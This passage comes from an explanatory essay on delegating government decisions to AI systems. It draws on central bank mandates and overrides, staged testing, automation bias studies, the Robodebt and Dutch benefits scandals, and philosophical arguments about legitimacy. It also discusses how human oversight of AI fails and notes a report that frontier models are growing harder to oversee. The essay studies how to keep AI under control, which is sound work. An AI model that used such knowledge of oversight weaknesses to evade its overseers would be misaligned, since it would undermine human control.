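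These statements are not binding, and a citizen could not rely on them in court. They also do not define control, so a minister who approves a thousand AI recommendations a day and an engineer who can switch off a relay could both claim to have it. To make either claim enforceable, a legislature would have to specify by statute who may stop the system, how quickly, and what happens to decisions the system has already made.

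## Writing the mandate, testing the system and keeping an override

Once the law allows a delegation, it needs a written mandate. Central bank law is a good model because legislatures have revised it repeatedly, sometimes after a public quarrel. The table lists six things a mandate should contain, with examples from central banks and from an imaginary AI system that decides whether to close the water company's reservoir supply.

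| Part of the mandate | Central banks | AI system for the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Inflation of 2% in Britain | Close the supply when the chance of an outbreak exceeds the threshold; count missed outbreaks and needless closures |
| Forbidden actions | The Bank of Canada may not lend the federal government more than a third of its estimated yearly revenue | Never close the supply for more than 24 hours; never change the threshold |
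| Choices reserved to the principal | The Treasury defines price stability | The council sets the threshold at 5% and decides who gets water tankers |
| Reporting duties | The Governor of the Bank of England explains large misses in an open letter | Log every probability and decision; report missed contamination within a day |
| End date | Canada's new framework covers 2027 to 2031 | Two years, or sooner if the supplier changes the model |
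| Override | The Treasury may direct the Bank of England in extreme circumstances, subject to votes in Parliament | The engineer on duty can reverse any decision at once; the council can suspend the system by a published vote |

The Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) sets the lending limit and requires the government to repay such loans within three months of the end of its financial year. These rules make it harder for a government to pay for a deficit by having the central bank create money. But the Bank may still buy government bonds, so anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions should check for other ways to get the same result.

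### Goals, reports and end dates

A measurable goal can leave an important value judgment open. *The MPC's remit and trade-off management* (Harrison and Waldron, 2026) describes the British committee's instructions as an incomplete contract because they set the inflation target but not how much weight to give output, the *λ* in Rogoff's model.

A reporting duty partly makes up for this. When inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. Because the trigger is a fixed number, the Governor can't decide whether to write. The letter must explain why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to 2% should take and how the committee has weighed inflation against output. The Chancellor replies with a view on whether that balance is right. The Bank of England (2026) wrote such a letter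 after inflation reached 3.3% in March.

Coglianese and Lai argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) that machine learning could make delegation more accountable, because an algorithm works only if someone states its goal with mathematical precision. This applies to a model with an objective function, but less to a language model that follows written instructions. A precise objective also does not show who chose its numbers, as when the developer wrote one without knowing that it valued an outbreak of illness at 20 million.

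An AI system's mandate needs some clauses that a central bank's does not. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) recommends deciding before deployment what data a system may use, when it must refer a case to a person, and which results should pause it automatically. Santoro would also make suppliers show that these limits work before they win the contract. The reservoir system, for example, could refer a case to an engineer whenever two sensors disagree, and pause after a single missed contamination.

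Mandates' end dates vary. The British Treasury restates its inflation target every year, while Canada's government and central bank renew theirs every five years. In November 2026 they kept the target at 2%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026). The Bank of England has told members of Parliament that setting the target annually is unusual, though it wants to keep the framework's core principles, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026).

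Renewing the mandate often gives politicians more chances to change the goal before an election, but renewing it rarely can leave an outdated goal in place. A short term has a further advantage for an AI system, because the supplier may replace the model several times in five years. The mandate should also specify what happens if nobody renews it. If the delegate is new and little tested, it is safer for the power to return to the principal by default.

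### Why a public override protects both sides

The 1946 law that nationalised the Bank of England let the Treasury give it directions whenever the public interest required, with no duty to publish them. Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, show how awkward this broad power was. Members of Parliament kept asking the Treasury to use it. In 1953, one wanted the Bank to issue notes with the new Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, considered using the power to direct the Bank's emergency lending. His officials advised that this might be legal, but he feared a public row with the Governor would be disastrous.

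The reserve power over interest rates, which dates from 1998, is much narrower. It applies only in "extreme economic circumstances", a phrase Parliament deliberately left undefined. When asked for examples during the bill's passage, a Treasury minister said she did not think sterling's forced exit from the European exchange rate mechanism in 1992 would have qualified, but a war that disrupted oil supplies might. No government had used the power by 2020.

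Salib, a Bank of England lawyer writing in a personal capacity, and Skinner suggest that a narrow, public override may protect a central bank better than having none. American law gives the president no such power over interest rates, and Nixon pressed the Fed's chair in private instead. A British governor under similar pressure can reply that the Chancellor is free to make an order and defend it in Parliament. The government benefits too, because it can act in an emergency and can otherwise tell angry voters that the decision belongs to the Bank. A minister could still apply secret pressure by threatening to use the power.

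How difficult an override should be is partly an economic question. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann added a costly override to Rogoff's model. Suppose a central banker gives output a weight of 0.2, society and the government give it 0.5, and people expect inflation of 0.8%, as they would under this banker. After a shock that lowers output by *s* per cent, the government's preferred inflation rate is (4.8 + *s*)/6 points above the banker's, and overriding the banker reduces society's loss by

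1.5 × ((4.8 + *s*)/6)².

This gain is about 1 when there is no shock, 2.5 after a 3% shock and 9.1 after a 10% shock. If overriding had no drawback for the government, it would do so every time, and the inflation bias would return. If overrides were impossible, a 10% shock would leave output 8.3% below normal, compared with 5.9% under the government's preferred policy. If publicity and parliamentary votes reduce the gain by the equivalent of 5, the government will override only after shocks larger than about 6%. The power can affect policy even if the government never uses it, because a banker who expects an override after a 10% shock may allow 3.1% inflation instead of 2.5%, just enough to avoid one.

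Canada created its override after a fight between the government and the central bank. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government, which thought monetary policy was too tight, introduced a bill to declare the post of the bank's governor, James Coyne, vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill and the Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned anyway. *Don’t Take It for Granted* (Ambler, Kronick and Koeppl, 2025) reports that his successor accepted the job only on condition that the government clarify who was ultimately responsible for monetary policy.

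Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to give the governor of the Bank of Canada a written directive, after consulting the governor and with the cabinet's approval. The directive must be specific and cover a set period, and the minister must publish it immediately and put it before Parliament. The Fraser Institute's undated article *Ottawa threatening Bank of Canada’s independent image* reports that no government had used the power. Ambler and colleagues note that a directive would probably lead the governor to resign, which gives the government a reason not to issue one.

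Ambler and colleagues also say the government must publish its reasons, but the Act requires the minister to publish only the directive. Publishing the reasons should be compulsory, because without them voters cannot tell whether the minister acted because of an emergency or because an election was coming.

Under one proposal, the minister would bring a motion to Parliament before issuing a directive. Financial markets could then react before the directive took effect, which might deter a reckless government but could make a real crisis worse. Britain's procedure, in which an order takes effect immediately and lapses unless Parliament approves it, is better suited to emergencies.

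In 2024 Australia kept its power to override the Reserve Bank, although an independent review had recommended repealing it, according to InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024). The reviewers argued that comparable countries had no such power in their central bank laws, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Britain and Canada both have such a power in theirs. Many members of the public feared losing a check on an unelected board.

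An AI system needs separate rules for stopping it and for redirecting it. The engineer on duty at the reservoir must be able to stop the system without asking anyone. Changing its threshold from 5% to 20% is a political decision, so the council should have to vote on it and publish its reasons.

### Testing an AI system in stages

Before giving an AI system any authority, the water company can run it alongside the engineers who currently make the decision. The system receives the same readings and records what it would have done, but nobody acts on its decisions. Engineers then examine the cases where it disagreed with them. Laboratory tests can show whether the water was contaminated, so the company does not have to assume that the engineers were right.

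Coglianese and Lai argue that agencies should ask whether an AI system does better than people at the same task, not whether it is perfect. They list many weaknesses in human decisions, including fatigue and groupthink, and cite one estimate that machine learning could help inspectors find up to 600% more violations of water pollution rules. That figure was a projection, and a trial alongside real inspectors would show how many more violations the system helps them find in practice.

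In the next stage, the system recommends and engineers decide. If the engineers see every recommendation, the company can no longer tell what they would have decided without it. The company can instead withhold the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and compare the results. This would show whether the advice improves decisions, which even accurate advice may not do.

The system should start making decisions only after that, and at first only within tight limits. For example, it could close one district's supply for up to six hours, no more than twice a month. The company should set the conditions for widening these limits before this stage begins, because it is tempting to lower the standard for a system that has already cost a lot of money.

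### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than the bound in the table, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The table also shows how long the trials would take if the reservoir had two contamination emergencies a year.

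| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at two emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 10 years |
| 100 | 3% | 50 years |
| 300 | 1% | 150 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 years |

Even after ten years without a failure, the system could therefore still have a true failure rate of one in seven emergencies, and the supplier will have changed the model several times by then.

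Trials are often less independent than they look. If 300 readings come from 30 storms, and readings from the same storm nearly always succeed or fail together, the readings count as only about 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good systems. A system that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The company could allow one failure, but it would need about 470 trials to support the same 1% bound. It has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance; otherwise, it could keep testing until the system had a lucky run.

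Simulation can provide thousands of trials in a day. Engineers can simulate a flood and a sensor failure at once, repeat the same emergency with each new version of the model, and test situations too dangerous to create on purpose. But 300 simulated trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1% only for the kinds of emergency in the simulator. If the simulator omits a kind that makes up one in ten real emergencies, and the system always fails in those, the overall failure rate could be as high as 11%. More simulated trials would not reveal the omission. People who did not build the simulator can look for omissions, and engineers can check its predictions against ordinary days and real near misses.

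### Does human supervision work?

Many governments respond to doubts about an AI system by requiring a person to review its decisions. This helps only if the person notices mistakes, and people tend to accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automatic aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

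Experience does not fully protect people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

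People do not always defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. How much people defer probably depends on the task, the time available and whether they can check the advice independently.

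A reviewer can also make results worse by rejecting good recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 6 of the mistakes but also reverses 2% of the 990 correct recommendations leaves 4 mistakes and adds about 20, so the final decisions contain about 24 mistakes instead of 10.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found this pattern more widely in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Teams usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI system, but adding a person to a better AI system tended to reduce performance. The losses were mainly on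 tasks that involved making a decision. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems now outperform people on more tasks.

In a randomised trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

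In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported a much better result from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk, then two radiologists read each of the highest-risk scans and one read each of the others. The AI group's radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, while doing 44% fewer readings. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. Using software to help decide where radiologists concentrate their effort seems to work better than asking a person to approve every output.

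In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the supervision the policies require. He argues that the policies also make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because buyers and developers can blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that the proposed supervision works before using a system.

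Santoro makes a related criticism, which he calls the oversight fallacy. A reviewer at the end of the process sees the output but not the choices that produced it. In his hypothetical example, a city's AI system balances costs against environmental and performance targets, and infrastructure spending gradually shifts to neighbourhoods that are already doing well. An official could find every decision reasonable and never notice the shift.

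Human review is still useful despite these criticisms, because a person can listen to someone the decision affects and learn facts that are not in the data. But an agency should measure the reviewers as well as the system. It can mix cases with known mistakes into their normal work and record how many mistakes they catch, how many good recommendations they reject and how long they spend on each case. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, are becoming harder to oversee, so agencies should repeat these measurements whenever they change models.

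### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded that welfare recipients repay benefits, though many had never been overpaid. The scheme used a fixed rule rather than AI, but it shows how a government can keep an automated system running despite repeated warnings.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported with their yearly income from the tax office. Staff used to investigate any differences, sometimes by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency told people to explain a difference themselves, often years later. If they did not reply or could not find the records, a computer divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

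Averaging works only for people whose income never changes. Suppose someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives 1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit is 500 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, the system calculates that the person should have received only 50 a fortnight and owes 5,850, although the person owes nothing. People with irregular work were the most likely to have this mismatch between averaged and reported income, and also the most likely to need benefits.

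Before automation, the agency dealt with about 20,000 cases a year. At the peak of the automated system, it sent out about 20,000 letters a week. Even if only one debt in ten was wrong, a careful check of 50 files would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one incorrect debt.

But officials already had warnings that the scheme might be unlawful. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers advised that using averaged income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the need for new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling from a higher authority, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method in other cases. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that the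 method was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version.

The government had expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion. In November 2019 it conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of this. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

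A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

A better mandate could have limited the damage. The scheme's main measure of success was money saved, so a false debt that someone paid counted as a success. The mandate could have counted false debts as failures and required a pause if tribunals cancelled more than a small share of the debts. It could also have required the agency to publish adverse legal advice and tribunal rulings. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, but they had political and career reasons not to. An automatic pause triggered by a published number depends less on their willingness to admit a mistake.

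### Keeping the delegation reversible

The right to take back a power is of little use if nobody else can do the job. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its AI models, treats whether power can be taken back as a separate issue from how well a system performs. Anthropic expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows, but it considers giving them irrevocable high-stakes power a much bigger step. It says this step calls for "extreme caution" and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. This company policy does not bind governments that buy its models.

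A government could also make a delegation irrevocable by accident. If the water company's engineers stop judging contamination themselves, they may be unable to take over after five years, even though the council can still legally switch the system off. Skills can fade sooner than that. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

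The reservoir engineers could keep their skills by deciding a random tenth of cases without seeing the system's advice. This would also let the company keep comparing their decisions with the system's. The company needs enough trained staff to handle an emergency, which takes more people than a normal day. It also needs a manual procedure that works with the computers switched off. US and allied cybersecurity agencies similarly advise operators of critical infrastructure to practise manual control.

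Relying on one supplier is also risky. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier might go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or neglect its security, and that a government could be blackmailed through a system it cannot do without. A second supplier reduces this risk only if it can take over quickly and does not depend on the same underlying model. The company could send the second system the same readings every day and let it make the decisions for one week each year. The contract should also give the company its own copy of the records and settings, in a form another supplier can use.

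The company should include the cost of spare staff and a second supplier when it first compares the system with existing practice. If the system saves 5 million a year but a working fallback costs 2 million, the real saving is 3 million. A manager under pressure to cut costs may see the fallback as waste, especially after several years without a failure. The mandate can protect the fallback by requiring the company to run the reservoir without the AI system for a few days each year and publish the results.

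## Judging whether a delegated decision is legitimate

People may object that a delegate has no right to decide for them, even when the delegation is lawful, well tested and easy to reverse. Their objection concerns *legitimacy*, which here means the government's moral right to enforce the decision. Some philosophers think this right can come mostly from deciding competently. Others think it depends on who decides and on what citizens can do about the decision.

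### The right to competent decisions

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan starts with three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts because the defendant is Muslim. Brennan argues that the state should not enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty. Telling the defendant that most juries are competent, or that this one decided its other cases well, would not justify enforcing the verdict.

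Brennan concludes that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to greatly change their prospects, on the basis of an incompetent decision. He calls this the *competence principle* and applies it to governments because people cannot walk away from their decisions. One of his examples is a central bank whose bad monetary policy helps to turn a recession into a depression. His main target is the electorate. He would allow only people who can show some political competence to vote, which is a moderate form of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know more. He admits that some people could reasonably object to any such test, but thinks that letting incompetent voters decide is a greater injustice.

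The principle supports letting a central bank set interest rates if politicians would set them badly. But it requires only a minimum level of competence, rather than giving power to whoever is most competent, so a finance minister with good advisers might also qualify.

Sætra (2020) goes further in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, arguing that a society should carry out the policies that best serve its own moral values, and that AI may one day be better than people at finding them. If so, he argues, AI should have the power to choose policies. To test this argument, he imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it clearly outperforms human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

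Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this. He concluded that using such a system could be legitimate if people set society's basic goals, kept control of the system, and had a backup.

Brennan's principle does not clearly settle whether to use the box. He compares a bad jury to a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor's alphabet soup happens to spell. That method is wrong because it exposes the patient to needless risk, and a thoroughly tested box does not. But Brennan also says that a jury's verdict lacks legitimacy if the jury used poor reasoning or none, and nobody can say whether the box reasons well. Tests are therefore enough if people only have a right to protection from careless risks, but not if they also have a right to a properly reasoned decision.

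### Dahl's case against guardians

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl answered Plato's argument for rule by a wise few, which Dahl called *guardianship*. He first argued that governing requires moral judgment, which is not a technical skill that some people can master for everyone else. Nuclear strategy was one of his main examples. Weapons experts knew far more about missiles than the public did, but this did not qualify them to decide when, if ever, a country should use those weapons.

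Language models do not agree on moral questions either. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a test of four models on dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves five. When this only required pulling a lever, all four models did it more often than human participants. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude was very reluctant, while the other three were willing. If a health ministry let one of these models allocate scarce treatment, its choice of model would also be a choice of moral outlook. Testers have no agreed answers to check the models against, although the models' disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that governments have no established science for deciding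 what goal to optimise.

Dahl's second answer was that nobody can safely trust guardians with power, because they may neglect or exploit people who have no means of removing them. The computer scientist Bryan Ford applies this to AI in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020). He argues that a system trained on past records cannot follow changes in what people want and, unlike a human dictator, does not eventually die. Sætra replies that power cannot corrupt a machine with no moral nature. That may remove the problem of greed, but it does not answer Ford's point about changing wishes, and power can still corrupt the people who control the machine.

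Delegation to central banks can meet both of Dahl's objections because he distinguished between delegating a decision and giving up final control. Patients can follow a doctor's advice and still change doctors. Parliament can amend the Bank of England Act by an ordinary vote, so the Monetary Policy Committee is a delegate rather than a guardian. The European Central Bank is a harder case, because taking back its powers would require every member state to agree. Both banks also make some moral judgments, such as how much unemployment to accept while bringing inflation down. These judgments are easier to defend if the range of choice is narrow and elected politicians have openly discussed it.

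### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who is an excellent nutritionist may be right about your diet, but she can't order you to follow her advice. Rost uses this argument against rule by a superintelligent system, and cites Daniel Viehoff's similar conclusion that one can reject epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable) without doubting that experts know more.

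Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Claims about who is wise rarely meet this standard. If educated people had extra votes, for example, others could reasonably suspect them of sharing biases that nobody had identified. Estlund also thinks results matter. Tossing a coin between two policies would treat everyone equally, but he favors democracy because it is fair and also tends to produce better decisions than a coin toss would.

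Members of the Monetary Policy Committee can set interest rates because Parliament created the committee and the law provides for their appointment. Expertise alone does not give them this power, since plenty of equally good economists have no vote. Politicians have trouble keeping promises about inflation, which also gave Parliament a reason to delegate that does not depend on ranking people by wisdom.

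A legislature could authorise an AI system in the same way, so Estlund's argument is much stronger against a system that takes power on the grounds that it is superior than against one given a limited task by statute. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to rule by knowledgeable people do not apply to rule by AI. It proposes another objection, that people ruled in this way would have too little opportunity to achieve anything moral together. If a machine ordered a country to abolish slavery, for instance, the citizens could hardly take credit for it. This is a serious reason not to delegate decisions about basic rights, but it has less force for decisions such as setting interest rates, which few people would regard as moral achievements.

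### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) objects to asking citizens for *blind deference*, which means expecting them to obey decisions they cannot check or influence. She agrees that people often have to rely on others' judgment, but thinks they should keep enough control to resist a decision they cannot accept. She also objects on practical grounds. Many policies work only if citizens cooperate, so a government that acts without persuading them may not get the results its experts promised.

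Political authority depends on a community's permission, which the community can withdraw. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) applies this to a superintelligent adviser. If everyone believes that the system's judgment is better than any person's, nobody seems qualified to reject it, and the permission becomes unconditional. This could happen even if the system only makes recommendations.

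Most citizens cannot check an inflation forecast, but they can see prices rise. Economists outside the Bank of England criticise its forecasts, newspapers report how members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted, and politicians can campaign for a different inflation target. These checks make deference to the committee far from blind. A central bank that kept its votes, forecasts and reasons secret would not pass Lafont's test, even if it held inflation at exactly 2%.

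### Citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means

Thomas Christiano's *The Rule of the Many* (1996) proposes a division of labour. Citizens choose society's aims, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens then need less knowledge, since they can decide how much they dislike inflation without understanding monetary economics. But the experts have to pursue the citizens' aims sincerely, and somebody has to notice if they do not. In a 2012 essay, Christiano suggests that people with overlapping knowledge can help with this checking. A minister's adviser may know enough economics to question an economist, and a journalist may know enough to question the adviser.

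British interest rates fit this division between aims and means fairly well, since the Treasury defines the target and the committee chooses the rate. Sætra wants the same division for AI. But the means often change the aims.

A 2022 German law requires 2% of the country's land to be available for wind turbines by 2032. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites a survey in which 81% of Germans wanted wind power to expand faster after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In an older survey, about 50% accepted wind farms on land in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Someone who supports the national aim has not necessarily agreed to a turbine near their home. Whoever chooses the sites also has to weigh cheap electricity against landscapes, wildlife and local objections.

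Experts can reduce this problem by taking the main options back to whoever delegated the decision. Suppose the cheapest plan puts turbines within 500 metres of 40,000 homes, and another plan costs 10% more but puts them that close to only 10,000. Legislators can choose between the two plans, or lower the 2% target if they dislike both. The experts can then select individual sites. This takes time, so it works much better for siting wind farms than for responding to a failing power grid.

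Ford sets a stricter limit. He would let AI detect whether a car stopped at a junction, but not decide, or even recommend, whether police should stop the driver. He calls detection *mechanism* and the choice of whom to stop *policy*. His rule guards against officials who accept every recommendation, but it would apparently have prevented Greece from letting an algorithm choose which travellers to test. The rule seems too strict for a task with an agreed goal, small burdens and results within two days.

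### Reasons, blame and the chance to object

Central bankers can also hide their motives, so it would be unfair to demand complete access to an AI system's thinking. A more reasonable test is whether its published reasons and data support the decision. For example, a central bank could give independent economists all the reasons and data offered as justification for an interest rate of 4%, and ask whether they find that rate defensible. A system fails this test if its answer depends on a pattern that nobody can put into words, even if its past decisions turned out well.

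Ford also finds explanations insufficient, because many different sets of rules could meet the same goal and a learning algorithm will pick the one that best fits past data, including past prejudices. An agency can partly address this objection by publishing the alternatives it considered and naming the person who chose among them.

Blame is harder to assign. Sætra notes that people already hold someone other than the computer responsible when AI makes decisions with moral consequences. It is fair to blame a minister for buying an untested system or ignoring warnings, but less fair to blame them for a single mistake that nobody could have foreseen. For thousands of border tests, it is probably enough that someone answers for the overall error rate. After a lockdown or a decision to go to war, people want to question someone who weighed that particular choice. A more accurate system would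 not meet this demand, so the demand is a lasting reason to keep rare and grave decisions with people.

A formal right to object can achieve little. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt as reasons legal scholars worry about algorithms in public administration. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often made them repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. It also used a machine-learning model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

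Those parents needed a way to challenge the rule as well as their own bills. By contrast, no borrower can appeal against Bank Rate, and people can object only by pressing for a different target or law. When a delegate decides individual cases, people should be able to challenge both its rules and its individual decisions. They also need to know that a system was involved and what information it used, or they will not know what to dispute.

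### Do people accept AI decisions?

Researchers have asked the public about several kinds of government decision. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (*Democracy by algorithm*, 2025) surveyed people in the UK and Japan in November 2024. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 2025) ran an experiment in which British participants read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail work. Lünich and colleagues asked Germans to judge decisions about wind power sites. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) questioned people in 69 countries online, but its participants were not representative, and two-thirds were under 35.

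| Decision | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps members of parliament to decide | 990 in the UK; 2,117 in Japan | Average support of 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| AI decides instead of members of parliament | The same people | Average support of 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan |
| AI helps officials to choose wind power sites | 1,205 in Germany | Slightly worse than officials alone at reflecting citizens' views; no detectable difference in procedure or results |
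| AI does routine tax, welfare and bail work, with clear benefits | 1,198 in the UK | Trust in government rises from 3.21 to 3.71, but so does the feeling of losing control |
| AI sets a criminal sentence | About 1,100 in 69 countries | 70.6% say never, even if AI is more accurate |
| AI decides the rules everyone lives under | The same people | 65.8% say never, even if AI is more accurate |

People object much less to AI that helps politicians than to AI that replaces them. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI making decisions instead of members of parliament. UK graduates were more favourable than others to AI that helps but less favourable to AI that takes over, so a lack of education does not fully explain the opposition to handing over decisions. The German experiment did not test AI acting alone, but *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes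 an earlier experiment, from 2020, in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate.

Wuttke and colleagues also told some participants about one of three risks: that the government might come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody might understand them. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 on a seven-point scale when humans did the work to about 5.4 when participants read any of these warnings about AI. Trust in government fell below its original level, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted less AI. The effects were similar for tax, welfare and bail. Participants had just read a paragraph about the risk, so the experiment may exaggerate what people would feel in daily life, but it suggests that support based on convenience could disappear after a scandal.

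Many participants in CIP's survey distinguished, as Estlund does, between knowing better and being in charge. Although 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, only 3.7% wanted an AI system to make community decisions on their behalf, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do so. About half preferred to decide for themselves with AI explaining the issues.

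Some people would accept AI sharing power with politicians. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. Voters were less enthusiastic in Tama, a Japanese city of 150,000 people, where an "AI mayor" candidate received 516 votes in 2022, fewer than in an earlier attempt.

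Opinions can also change quickly. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and another 1,488 in mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations they asked about. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026.

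### Being accepted and being legitimate

Engel distinguishes between descriptive legitimacy, meaning that people accept a decision as rightful, and normative legitimacy, meaning that it *is* rightful. Surveys can measure only the first. Many Australians paid Robodebt bills without complaint, but the government still had no right to the money. Conversely, a rise in interest rates may be unpopular but legitimate.

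Even the reasons people give for wanting a say can be misleading. In an experiment by Engel and colleagues, participants paid 30% of their earnings in tax, which went to organisations on a list. They were willing to pay for more influence over which organisations received it. But most also believed, correctly, that other participants would choose organisations they liked. Engel concludes that participants wanted influence mainly to get a good result. This supports Brennan more than Lafont, although choosing a charity in a laboratory is far less serious than living under a law.

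Public opinion still matters to a normative judgment of legitimacy. If two-thirds of people reject AI lawmaking even when they assume it is more accurate, a government will struggle to claim that every reasonable person could accept it. Estlund would first ask which objections are reasonable. Lafont would add that unwilling citizens may not cooperate. Brennan considers a competent decision better than an incompetent one, even when the public prefers the incompetent one.

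### Questions for judging an existing delegation

Someone judging an existing delegation can ask the questions in the table below. Competence comes first because none of these philosophers would defend a delegate that regularly decides badly. They disagree more about a delegate that decides well but fails on a later question.

| Question | How the rival views differ |
|---|---|
| Does the delegate decide competently, compared with whoever would decide otherwise? | This matters most to Brennan and Sætra; for Dahl, Estlund and Lafont, it cannot be enough |
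| Did elected politicians knowingly give it this power, for reasons that its critics could accept? | Estlund would insist on this; Brennan would tolerate some reasonable objections to get better decisions |
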